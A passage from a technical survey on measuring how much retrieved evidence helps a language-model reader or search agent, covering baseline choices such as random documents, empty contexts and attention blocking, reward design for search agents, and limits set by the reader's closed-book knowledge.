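Each pair *d*ⱼ, *s*ⱼ comes from a search the agent made for a different question in the same training batch, and *N* is 3. The log-probabilities are averages over the tokens of the gold answer *y*, so the unit is nats per token. Liang and colleagues call the result "information gain" but point out that it is not Shannon's quantity.

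They chose random documents because an empty context differs from a real one in length and layout as well as in information. Documents from other questions are about as long and have the same format, but are unlikely to contain information about the topic. Any remaining difference should therefore come from the content of the search results.

The formula also keeps the agent's own words the same in both conditions. In one example, the agent must name the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, and the gold answer is Maximilian Wundt. The first search identifies the psychologist as Wilhelm Wundt and also happens to return his father's name. The gold answer's log-probability is −2.07 with these results and −3.59 with random ones, a gain of 1.52.

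The agent then searches for Wilhelm Wundt's father. The log-probability is −0.41 with the new results and −1.15 with random documents in their place, a gain of 0.74 nats. The random documents contain nothing about Wundt, but −1.15 is still 0.92 higher than the −2.07 recorded after the first search, probably because the agent's new query names Wilhelm Wundt and asks for his father. A method that credited each search with the whole change since the previous one would give the second search 1.66 nats, more than twice what its documents contributed.

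### Which comparison trains the best agent?

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and summaries that contained the gold answer. They used the gain as an extra reward for the words of each query, and repeated the training with other comparison conditions. The table shows average exact match over seven question-answering datasets.

| Comparison condition used in the reward | Average exact match |
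|---|---|
| Random documents and their summary | 0.430 |
| Random documents, with the agent's original summary | 0.428 |
| Low-ranked documents from the same search | 0.414 |
| Empty | 0.403 |
| No gain in the reward | 0.403 |

The scores of the full method had a standard deviation of about 0.005 over three training runs, so the first two results are practically the same. The empty condition did no better than leaving the gain out of the reward. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length. They report that the empty condition fell furthest behind on multi-hop questions, where an agent searches several times and the bias could build up. They think low-ranked documents did worse than random ones because low-ranked documents share some of the query's topic, which reduces the contrast.

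These training results don't show which condition measures information most accurately. In the Wundt example, the agent's second summary says that Wilhelm Wundt's father was Maximilian Wundt. If that original summary stays in the prompt when random documents replace the real ones, the comparison condition contains the gold answer, and the measured gain should be far too small. Yet the agent trained with the original summaries scored 0.428. Either such summaries were less common than the example suggests, or a reward can train an agent well without measuring the gain accurately.

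The empty condition may also have failed because of unsuitable thresholds rather than poor measurement. The researchers process the gains with several fixed thresholds before using them, and they chose these for the method with random documents. If switching to an empty context added 0.4 nats to every gain, the ranking of the searches would stay the same, but many uninformative searches could pass a threshold meant to exclude them. Retuning the thresholds for each condition would have made the comparison fairer.

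A direct test of accuracy would need searches whose value the researchers already knew. For example, they could insert a passage with a known effect on the reader's success rate and check which comparison condition gave the closest estimate of that effect.

### Three searches and a threshold

The most important threshold sets any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 nats to zero. Liang and colleagues explain why with three searches from their training runs. The Wundt question appears again, with slightly different values.

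| Question | Log-probability with real results | With random documents | Gain (nats per token) | Reward from the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology? | −1.82 | −3.54 | 1.72 | Kept |
| What is the capital of France? | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.13 | Set to zero |
| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.24 | Set to zero |

In the Wundt case, the search raised the typical probability of an answer token from about 0.03 to 0.16. The search for the capital of France added little because the agent already knew the answer. The agent had also written that the capital was Paris before searching, and that sentence stays in the prompt in both conditions, so the small gain reflects the agent's notes as well as its prior knowledge.

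In the Eiffel Tower case, the query was sensible, the documents gave the correct year, and the agent's summary repeated it, but the gold answer was still less probable than with random documents. The documents also mention 1887, when construction began, and Liang and colleagues think this competing date drew some probability away from 1889. Without the threshold, training would have discouraged a good query.

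Removing the threshold lowered the average exact match from 0.430 to 0.416. The threshold affected 36% of searches at training step 50 and 28% at step 200. However, it does not distinguish between the reasons a gain is small. A vague search for "best picture movies", made while trying to find the director of a particular film, scored 0.08 because its results were useless, and the search about France scored 0.13 because its results were unnecessary. Setting both gains to zero may not matter for training, but anyone using the gain to evaluate a search engine would want to distinguish the two cases.

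Throughout training, about 27% of searches also had gains below −0.5, meaning that random documents left the gold answer noticeably more probable than the real results did. Some of these queries were surely bad, but others may have resembled the Eiffel Tower search. Liang and colleagues multiply negative gains by 0.1 to reduce the penalty. When they applied the full penalty instead, the agent gradually cut back to about one search per question, and its average exact match fell to 0.391.

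The gain can also distinguish searches when every answer is wrong. At the start of training, all five of the agent's attempts failed on about 58% of questions, so a reward for correctness could not distinguish between them. In one such case, a precise query returned a document naming the gold answer and scored 1.58, although the agent then answered wrongly.

### When irrelevant text disturbs the reader

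The main objection to random documents is that they may do something to the reader themselves. For a question *q*, evidence *e* and random text *r*, we can write the gain over random text as

log *p*(*y* | *q*, *e*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*) = [log *p*(*y* | *q*, *e*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*)] + [log *p*(*y* | *q*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*)].

The first bracket is the gain over showing the reader nothing. The second is the harm done by the random documents, which is added to the evidence's measured gain. Suppose a reader gives the gold answer a probability of 0.90 with no documents, 0.45 with random documents and 0.95 with the evidence. The gain is 0.08 bits over nothing and 1.08 bits over random documents, and the extra bit comes entirely from the harm done by the random documents.

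An effect of this size is realistic for some models. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first checked which facts each model knew. They then asked about those facts in multiple-choice questions with an "unknown" option, and added one to four irrelevant documents to the prompt. On one dataset, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Qwen2-7B 81%, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, only 6%. All three were instructed to combine the documents with their own knowledge.

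*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) treats this kind of suppression as a baseline that affects every model whenever the prompt contains a document. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that the baseline can be very low, so measuring it for each reader seems better than assuming it.

Real evidence also adds text to the prompt, so comparing it with random text cancels the disturbance if it comes from the prompt's length or layout. The comparison doesn't cancel the disturbance if the reader outputs "unknown" because the random documents contain no answer, since relevant evidence would not have that effect.

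The wording of the instructions also affects the result. When Cheng and colleagues told the models that the documents were insufficient and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-4o's rate of "unknown" answers fell from 50% to 13%. Prompting it to state its knowledge before answering lowered the rate to below 1%. So one sentence in the prompt could remove most of a gain over random documents, even if the evidence stayed the same.

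Jeripity Venkata found that instructions influence newer models similarly when a document contradicts what they know. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the document nearly every time when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A comparison with an empty context should therefore avoid instructions to answer from the documents, because a reader that obeys them with no documents will refuse to answer even when it knows the answer.

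Irrelevant text can also make a score look better. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) reported that adding random documents to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans et al., 2026) reproduced the effect and traced much of it to the prompt and the output limit. With the original settings, Llama 3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly given only the passage containing the answer, and 68.7% with twelve random documents added. Most of its answers to the shorter prompt were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. With a better prompt and room for longer answers, it scored 87.0% without the random documents and 85.4% with them.

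The shorter prompt was the faulty one here, which supports Liang and colleagues' worry about empty contexts. But the fault was in its format, and fixing that removed the apparent benefit of the random text. Adding fourteen random documents then lowered the scores of four recent models by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The passage containing the answer stayed in the prompt in these tests, so they measure how well a reader can find an answer among irrelevant text, not whether irrelevant text keeps the reader from using its own knowledge.

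### Length and competition

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a text's length from the effect of its content. Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long prompt and measured the probability that a model gave the right code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral text, such as random numbers, or similar statements about codes, some of which gave a different code for the same river.

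Neutral text was almost harmless. Surrounding the statement with 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered the log-probability of the right code by a median of 0.004 nats on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the same length of competing statements lowered it by 4.76 nats. In shorter prompts with competing text, the average drop for each of five small models was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats if no statement gave a rival code for the right river, and between 1.38 and 3.24 nats if at least one did.

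A language model's *attention* mechanism offers an explanation. When the model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much to draw on it, and the weights sum to one. If the evidence has an attention score of *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the weight on the evidence is

exp(*s*\*) / [exp(*s*\*) + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)].

A thousand unrelated tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, but a few statements that resemble the evidence can halve the evidence's weight. In Liu's trials, the weight on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, because Liu did not alter the weights to see whether the loss changed.

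If these results carry over to question answering, the added length of a few random documents should do little harm. The greater risk is that a substitute text contains a plausible rival answer, which is unlikely in documents from another question but quite likely in documents from the same search. This also makes the explanation of the Eiffel Tower result more plausible, since the real documents contained a rival date and the random ones presumably did not.

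The difference between topical and random distractors is clear in older models. When Mazuryk and colleagues placed ten random documents before the passage with the answer, Llama 2's accuracy stayed at about 56%. Ten documents related to the question but lacking the answer reduced it to 37%. *MUDDLE* (2026) therefore treats topical and random distractors as separate conditions.

However, low-ranked documents are not reliably neutral. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024), adding documents lowered the accuracy of Mistral's answers at every level of similarity to the question, and the size of the drop had no clear relation to the level. Low-ranked documents are therefore a poor baseline for measuring information, because nobody knows in advance how much they will help or distract.

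Length may still matter for other tasks and other kinds of filler. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. Padding a prompt with spaces to match the length of the evidence could therefore add more bias than it removes.

### Blocking attention to the evidence

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPO, a method meant to discourage agents from guessing an answer and then searching only to confirm it. CIPO scores a search by how much the results changed what the agent wrote next, and doesn't use the gold answer in that score.

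After reading the search results *E*, the agent writes its next action *a*, which consists of a thought and a new query. A frozen copy of the agent then scores the same *m* tokens twice. In one pass, it can read the results normally. In the other, the researchers block attention from the action to the results in every layer of the network. The results stay in the prompt, so its length and the position of every token are unchanged. The score is

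[log *p*(*a* | *h*, *E*) − log *p*(*a* | *h*, *E* blocked)] / *m*,

where *h* is everything that came before the results. A positive score means that the agent was more likely to write this action because it could read them.

Before the division by *m*, the average of this score has a standard name. If we average over all the actions that the agent might write with the results visible, we get

Σₐ *p*(*a* | *h*, *E*) × log [*p*(*a* | *h*, *E*) / *p*(*a* | *h*, *E* blocked)].

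This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the agent's behaviour with the results and its behaviour without them. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent can search next for either Canberra or Sydney. With the results blocked, it would choose Canberra with a probability of 0.30 and Sydney with 0.70. With the results visible, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. The divergence is

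0.80 × ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.70) ≈ 0.53 nats.

Suppose another agent assigns a probability of 0.70 to Canberra and 0.30 to Sydney, and a false document shifts these to 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence is again 0.53 nats. It measures how much the evidence changed the agent's beliefs, whether or not it moved them towards the truth. By contrast, the log-probability gain for the gold answer is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

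Guo and colleagues therefore combine the influence score with a reward for correct final answers. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the gold answer, averaged over seven datasets. The middle columns show how often the agent's reasoning depended on evidence that supported the gold answer and how often it depended on irrelevant evidence.

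| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Influence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

Rewarding influence alone more than doubled the use of both kinds of evidence, as the Canberra example would suggest. Adding the reward for correct answers made the agent far more selective. The improvement from 0.372 to 0.504 probably overstates the influence score's contribution. The first row repeats the scores of Search-R1, and other standard reinforcement learning algorithms reached up to 0.454 on the same model, apparently without an influence reward. Compared with the best of those, the influence score adds about 5 points.

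The researchers also changed which text they blocked while training the 3B model with both rewards. Blocking a random stretch of the prompt instead of the search results lowered F1 from 0.456 to 0.382. Blocking only the irrelevant evidence lowered it to 0.345, and the agent then used irrelevant evidence 45% of the time. This version gave the highest reward when irrelevant text had changed the agent's next action, so the agent learned to rely on such text.

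A separate test supports the claim that CIPO made agents rely more on the evidence they retrieved. GPT-5.5 judged whether each attempt was based mainly on that evidence or on the agent's own knowledge. It judged 41.9% of CIPO's attempts to be based mainly on the evidence, compared with 29.9% for a method that rewarded each search for making the gold answer more probable.

Blocking attention to the evidence holds more constant than any other condition, but the blocking itself can worsen the model's predictions. In Liu's experiment with 32,000 tokens of random numbers, blocking attention to the numbers worsened predictions by 1.20 nats and lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did almost no harm. Liu's explanation is that the blocked text leaves a long gap between the tokens the model can still read, and that models never encounter such gaps in training.

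That result also weakens the earlier conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) that length hurts accuracy even without distraction. The paper found that accuracy fell by at least 7.9% when 30,000 blocked tokens separated the evidence from the question. At least in retrieval, the blocking itself may have caused much of that loss.

A performance loss of this kind would make CIPO's influence scores too high, because blocking even irrelevant text would make the action less probable. The distortion is probably small, since CIPO blocks only one set of search results at a time, and the model in Liu's test still scored 93% with about 8,000 blocked tokens. An easy check would be to block an equally long irrelevant passage in the same position and subtract its score.

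### Choosing a comparison condition

The best starting point for measuring what evidence adds to a reader's prior knowledge is an empty context, with instructions that allow the reader to answer from memory. Comparing the reader's answers with and without the evidence also shows whether a system should retrieve documents at all, since the alternative is to answer from memory.

Random documents of similar length make a useful second comparison. If the evidence beats both comparisons, its content probably helped. If it beats only the random documents, the gain may exist only because they made the reader perform worse. Researchers should report both gains, because their difference shows how much irrelevant text affects that reader. When the gold answer is short, the extra measurement takes little computing time. Random documents may also be the better choice for training an agent that always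 sees documents after a search, though support for this comes mainly from Liang and colleagues' experiment.

A team deciding whether to replace its search engine should compare the new selector's evidence with the current engine's results. Low-ranked documents are suitable for testing whether a ranking puts the better documents first.

Deleting a document while keeping the finished chain of reasoning tests whether that reasoning still needs the document. Finding out what would have happened without the document requires rerunning the reader or agent from the point where it first saw the document. Blocking attention to the evidence is most useful when the intermediate steps have no gold answer and the aim is to see whether the evidence affected what the agent did next. The final answer then needs a separate check, because false evidence can influence the agent as much as true evidence.

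## What happens when the reader already knows the answer?

Evidence can't raise the probability of the gold answer above 1. If a reader gives that answer with probability *p* from the question alone, evidence can add at most 1 − *p* to its expected accuracy. The most it can add to the log-probability is

log 1 − log *p* = −log *p*.

If a reader already assigns probability *p* = 0.95 to the correct answer, evidence can raise its expected accuracy by at most 0.05 and the answer's log-probability by at most 0.074 bits. At temperature zero, a reader that already answers correctly cannot gain any accuracy.

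| Gold answer's probability without evidence | Largest accuracy gain | Largest log-probability gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.32 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.074 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 bits |

Losses have far more room, so on questions that the reader can answer alone, the gain is mostly a measure of harm.

Across a whole dataset, evidence can raise accuracy by at most 1 minus closed-book accuracy, and average log-probability by at most the reader's average log loss without evidence. A few hard questions can account for most of the possible gain. Suppose that, without evidence, the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.05 on another 10. Those 10 questions account for 68% of the possible accuracy gain and 87% of the possible log-probability gain.

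High closed-book accuracy also makes it harder to tell selectors apart. Suppose one selector's evidence corrects every wrong answer, another's corrects half of them, and neither spoils any right ones. The selectors differ by 25 points in accuracy if closed-book accuracy is 50%, but by only 2.5 points if it is 95%. By the paired formula, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 12 questions in the first case and about 156 in the second.

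Dividing a gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain can change which result looks better. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, retrieved passages raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points on TriviaQA and 22 points on Natural Questions. Llama's closed-book accuracy left room for a gain of 24 points on TriviaQA and 64 on Natural Questions. The actual gains were therefore 52% of the maximum on TriviaQA and 34% on Natural Questions.

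### What a gain near zero can mean

A gain near zero may mean that the evidence is poor, or that it is good but redundant for this reader. The gain does not measure whether the evidence would help someone else check the answer.

The closed-book score is the first thing to check. If the gold answer had a probability of 0.10 without the evidence and still has 0.10 with it, redundancy can't explain the lack of gain. If it started at 0.95, the researcher can learn almost nothing about the evidence's quality from the gain, and needs to try the same evidence on a reader that doesn't know the answer. The encyclopedia sentence about Canberra gave the weaker reader 3 bits, while an irrelevant sentence should give it about none. For the strong reader, both would score close to zero, much as the search for the capital of France did in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

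Zhang and colleagues define usefulness by correctness, but they point out that passages may have other value when the model can already answer. A passage can, for example, support the answer. A reader that is right 95% of the time is wrong once in every 20 answers, and a user who sees only the answers can't tell which one is wrong. A passage that names Canberra as the capital lets the user check. Researchers could measure this by treating the user as the reader. They would show people right and wrong answers, with and without the passages, and count how often people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The test needs wrong answers because people in Perez and colleagues' experiment often believed a wrong answer when they saw a well-chosen quotation.

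### Search benchmarks that models can answer from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much prior knowledge current search agents bring to the benchmarks used to test them. The researchers tested six models without tools on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose questions normally take long web searches to answer; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions; and GAIA, a set of general tasks for agents with tools. Closed-book scores averaged 38.9% across the 24 model-benchmark pairs and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without searching.

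These scores are *pass@4*, which counts a question as solved if at least one of four sampled answers is right. Guessing therefore raises the scores. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each try scores 1 − 0.90⁴, or 34%, and blind guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options scores 68%. The closed-book prompt also included an instruction to make a best educated guess when uncertain. A user who received four different answers would not know which one to believe, so having one correct answer among them is of little practical use.

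The largest possible accuracy gain depends on the accuracy of a single answer, which is lower than pass@4 unless the model is perfectly consistent. Average accuracy would be 9.7% if every solved question had exactly one right answer out of four, and 38.9% if all four were right, so the most the evidence could add is between 61 and 90 points. Even so, blind guessing can't explain a score of 44.5% on BrowseComp, where the answers are specific names and titles.

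Models that scored well without tools did not always gain the least from them. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 20.4% and gained 49.4 points, or 62% of the possible gain. MiniMax M2.5 started higher and gained 28.5 points, or 51% of the possible gain. The 100% ceiling therefore explains much of the difference in points between them. It does not explain the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where Seed 2.0 started at 50.2% and gained only 8 points with tools.

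The researchers then tested what happens when a search can't find the answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a part of BrowseComp with a fixed library of labelled documents, and removed every document that supported the gold answer. The agents could still search but found only irrelevant or superficially relevant text. All six models did worse than they had with no search. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with the blocked search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

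*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses, and that they go wrong when they find no confirmation. The prompts may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt encouraged guessing, while the default search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation with cross-checked sources. An agent following the search prompt may withhold a correct guess that it can't support. Giving agents the same permission to guess in both conditions would separate these explanations. Either way, blocked search is a poor baseline for measuring information, because it would make the missing documents look about 20 points more valuable than a closed-book baseline would.

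The agents' search records partly support the first explanation. More than half of their queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. Some of the unused documents may have been redundant, so the low rate doesn't prove that the models failed to read them.

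The researchers built a benchmark from recent facts. Annotators wrote 335 questions, each with at least one clue from the preceding 90 days. They started from records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and left out events that had received wide coverage. Reviewers rejected a question if they could replace all its recent sources with older ones.

Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, in similar amounts of time, so the new questions are probably not much harder to research.

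Prior knowledge may contribute more to an agent's score than its closed-book accuracy suggests, because it also helps the agent decide what to search for. An agent that half-remembers a name can look it up and confirm it, even if it would not have given that name as an answer without searching. This help also largely disappears on the fresh questions.

The models' ranking changed somewhat. DeepSeek v3.2 was last of the eleven on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of questions was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

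### One model, several closed-book scores

The ceiling depends on *p*, which depends on how the researcher asks the question. Ma and Hewitt tested GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA in several ways, all without documents.

| How GPT-OSS-20B answered | Closed-book accuracy | Room for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 45.2% | 54.8 points |
| With reasoning | 60.1% | 39.9 points |
| With reasoning and a cue to think step by step | 61.2% | 38.8 points |
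| With reasoning, after training for recall | 70.0% | 30.0 points |

The reasoning setting must therefore be the same in both conditions. A researcher who turned reasoning off for the closed-book test and on for the test with evidence would credit the evidence with about 15 points that come from reasoning. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In its closed-book tests, *LiveBrowseComp* turned reasoning off for DeepSeek V4, left it uncontrolled for MiniMax, and turned it on for the GLM, Kimi and Seed models. Turning reasoning off may partly explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low closed-book score and its large gain from tools.

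Reasoning helps models answer trivia questions, which is surprising because there is usually nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% correctly with reasoning off and 27.9% with it on. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 26.2%, so the additional computation seems to account for most of the improvement in single answers. When Qwen3-32B had more attempts at each question, reasoning nearly doubled the share it answered correctly at least once.

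Yang and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B that training can change the score without adding facts. The effect was no smaller in Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times the size. After training that rewarded correct answers, its score on Natural Questions without reasoning rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. Across the three smaller models they examined in detail, one or two attempts after training often matched the success rate of 16 or 32 attempts before it.

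Yang and colleagues also looked at questions for which the untrained model never produced the right answer in 128 attempts. After training on other questions, the models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly on the first try, so even 128 failures don't prove that a reader lacks a fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate what models store from what they can recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model passed the storage test for a fact if, given the article's text up to that point, it could supply the fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. It passed the recall test if it could answer four questions about the fact without the article, two in each direction (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). A model passed a question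 if more than half of its gradable attempts were correct.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. They could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with reasoning. Facts from rarely visited pages were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of these and 99.5% of the facts from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

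The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage questions but all four recall questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would appear to store 99% of the facts and recall 66%. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the reasoning models had failed to recall, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored, so the storage test seems to detect a real difference between the two groups of facts.

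To calculate the ceiling for a deployed reader, a researcher should question it as the deployed system will, with the same weights, instructions and reasoning setting, and take one answer per question if users get one answer. Tests designed to draw out everything the model has stored are better suited to deciding whether to improve the reader's recall instead of its search engine.

### Evidence that helps the reader recall

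Prior knowledge can increase the gain from evidence as well as limit it, because a passage that does not contain the answer may help the reader recall it. Calderon and colleagues' storage test relies on this effect. In the test, models see the article text up to just before the answer, and they can supply the answer far more often than when they see only a question.

To test the effect directly, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They put the remaining facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked who the tenth king of Nepal was, the model answered wrongly without help but correctly named Birendra when the prompt listed the earlier kings.

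A retrieved passage that listed the first nine kings should have the same effect. Its log-probability gain would be positive for this reader, which the definition of usable information allows because the passage makes the answer easier to predict. But the name of the tenth king would come from the reader's weights. A reader that had never stored the name would gain little, and a user could not check the answer against the passage. A positive gain therefore doesn't show that the evidence contains the answer or supports it.

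### Fresh questions and invented worlds

The most direct remedy for a low ceiling is to ask questions that the reader can't answer from its weights. On the fresh questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, scores without search were close to 0, so search had almost the whole range from 0 to 1 in which to improve them. Such questions are expensive, because each needs a skilled writer and several independent reviewers, and they go out of date. A fact that was new in the spring of 2026 may be in the training data of a model released that autumn, so a fixed set of questions gradually turns into another test of memory. The 90-day limit is approximate, because some facts leak before their official publication and training cutoffs differ between models.

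Using recent events also changes what the test measures. The researchers deliberately chose obscure events, and the best search strategy for an obscure vulnerability report may not be the best one for the questions people usually ask. Many of those questions are about old, well-known facts, where the reader's prior knowledge will affect the result in practice.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) avoids the problem of ageing by inventing facts. It consists of two matching collections of documents and tasks, one about real entities and the other about made-up ones. Stored facts can help only with the real entities, so the difference between a model's two scores estimates how much its factual knowledge contributes. Developers can generate new worlds automatically, which is much cheaper than hiring annotators every few months. But invented worlds leave out the ordinary interaction between knowledge and reading,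 such as when a deployed reader recognises a politician's name and uses what it knows to make sense of an ambiguous passage.

### Choosing a less knowledgeable reader

Researchers can also keep the questions and choose a reader that knows fewer of the answers. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) did this in *Think Big, Search Small*, which studies which part of a search system benefits most from a larger model. In their system, one model breaks the question into smaller ones, a second searches for the answers and writes short reports, and a fixed reader answers the original question from those reports. They tested two candidate readers on 3,869 questions without any evidence, and chose Qwen3-32B because it reached only 18.58% exact match, compared with 36.65% for DeepSeek. They reasoned that with DeepSeek as the reader, it would be hard to tell whether the system had found good evidence or the reader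 already knew the answer. They also say that Qwen used the reports faithfully, without discarding useful evidence.

This choice raised the accuracy ceiling from 63 points to 81 but didn't remove prior knowledge. The best version of the whole system scored 42.5%, so the questions that Qwen could answer alone might account for up to 44% of its correct answers. Cai and colleagues had already dropped 256 questions that the planning model answered without searching. DeepSeek could still answer more than a third of the remaining questions closed-book, so whether a model skips the search is a poor guide to whether it knows the answer.

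Replacing the reader also does not remove the other models' prior knowledge. When Cai and colleagues replaced the smallest planning model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose by about 11 points, which they attribute to better decomposition of the questions. They told the planner not to put candidate answers in its sub-questions, but prior knowledge of the subject can still help it write better sub-questions.

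The main drawback is that the results may be less relevant to the reader that developers will deploy. Qwen may need a passage that is redundant for DeepSeek, and it may misinterpret one that DeepSeek would interpret correctly. Because Qwen was the reader in every version of the system, the experiment can't show whether the same design would be best for DeepSeek. *Preference Is Not Intervention* cites ranking models that work for several readers, which is somewhat reassuring about ranking, but the decision to include a passage at all transfers less well between readers.

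A less knowledgeable reader is therefore suitable for comparing the quality of evidence from several selectors, but it can't show how much a deployed system would benefit from any of them. Developers who need to know both should also test the final candidates on the deployed reader, with enough questions to detect a small gain.

### Readers trained on anonymised text

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to produce readers that know as few facts as possible. Before training, a program replaced the names in every document with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder within a document, so the model could learn how texts refer back to people and places, but it could not connect facts about one person across documents. The researchers trained ordinary models on the original text for comparison, then fine-tuned both kinds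 on each task. When the anonymised model is used, the program also replaces the names in the question and evidence, and restores them in the answer.

The table shows the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. LAMA tests simple facts, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Dataset and training text | Without context | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, original text | 34.7% | 43.2% | 8.5 points |
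| LAMA, anonymised text | 3.9% | 48.5% | 44.6 points |
| SQuAD, original text | 33.4% | 55.9% | 22.5 points |
| SQuAD, anonymised text | 1.8% | 59.8% | 58.0 points |

On LAMA, the context appears to add five times as much for the anonymised model, mostly because that model scores so much lower without it. The anonymised model also scores higher with the context, so removing the names did not damage its reading. The advantage persisted with retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a version of the anonymised model trained on more text scored 44.9% with results from a simple search engine, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model.

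Part of the closed-book collapse probably comes from the format. If the answer is a name that appears nowhere in the input, the program has no placeholder to turn back into that name, so the model could hardly give the right answer even if it had stored the fact. The low scores show that these readers can't answer without evidence, as a measurement requires, but not that their weights contain no facts. The models must have learned some facts, since the program missed 10% to 13% of the names in the training text and left dates and numbers unchanged.

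Cohen and colleagues' models are also very different from the readers people use. The largest has 3 billion parameters, none was pretrained on more than 20 billion tokens, and each needs fine-tuning for every task. The placeholders discard information too. "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different ones, so the model may not link the two names to the same man. For that reason alone, a passage could seem useless to this reader even though an ordinary reader would have no difficulty with it.

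## How can one tell useless evidence from evidence the reader ignored?

A reader that ignores its evidence gives the same answers with or without it, so the measured gain is zero whatever the evidence contains. Suppose a reader answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and gives the same answer when the prompt includes an encyclopedia sentence about Canberra or a bread recipe. The sentence and the recipe both have zero gain, even though only the sentence is relevant. This is a practical concern for search agents, which may only be verifying what they already know, as the title of *LiveBrowseComp* suggests.

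A large positive gain is much easier to interpret. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested ten models on 98 questions about Mexican regulations, each with evidence that contained the answer. Accuracy was 16% to 36% closed-book and 97% to 100% with the evidence. The closed-book prompt allowed models to decline to answer, which may have lowered some models' accuracy by about ten points, but the gains were more than 60 points. The evidence never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, though this finding is weaker than it sounds because only six of the 980 answers with evidence were wrong.

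### Swapping the answer-bearing fact

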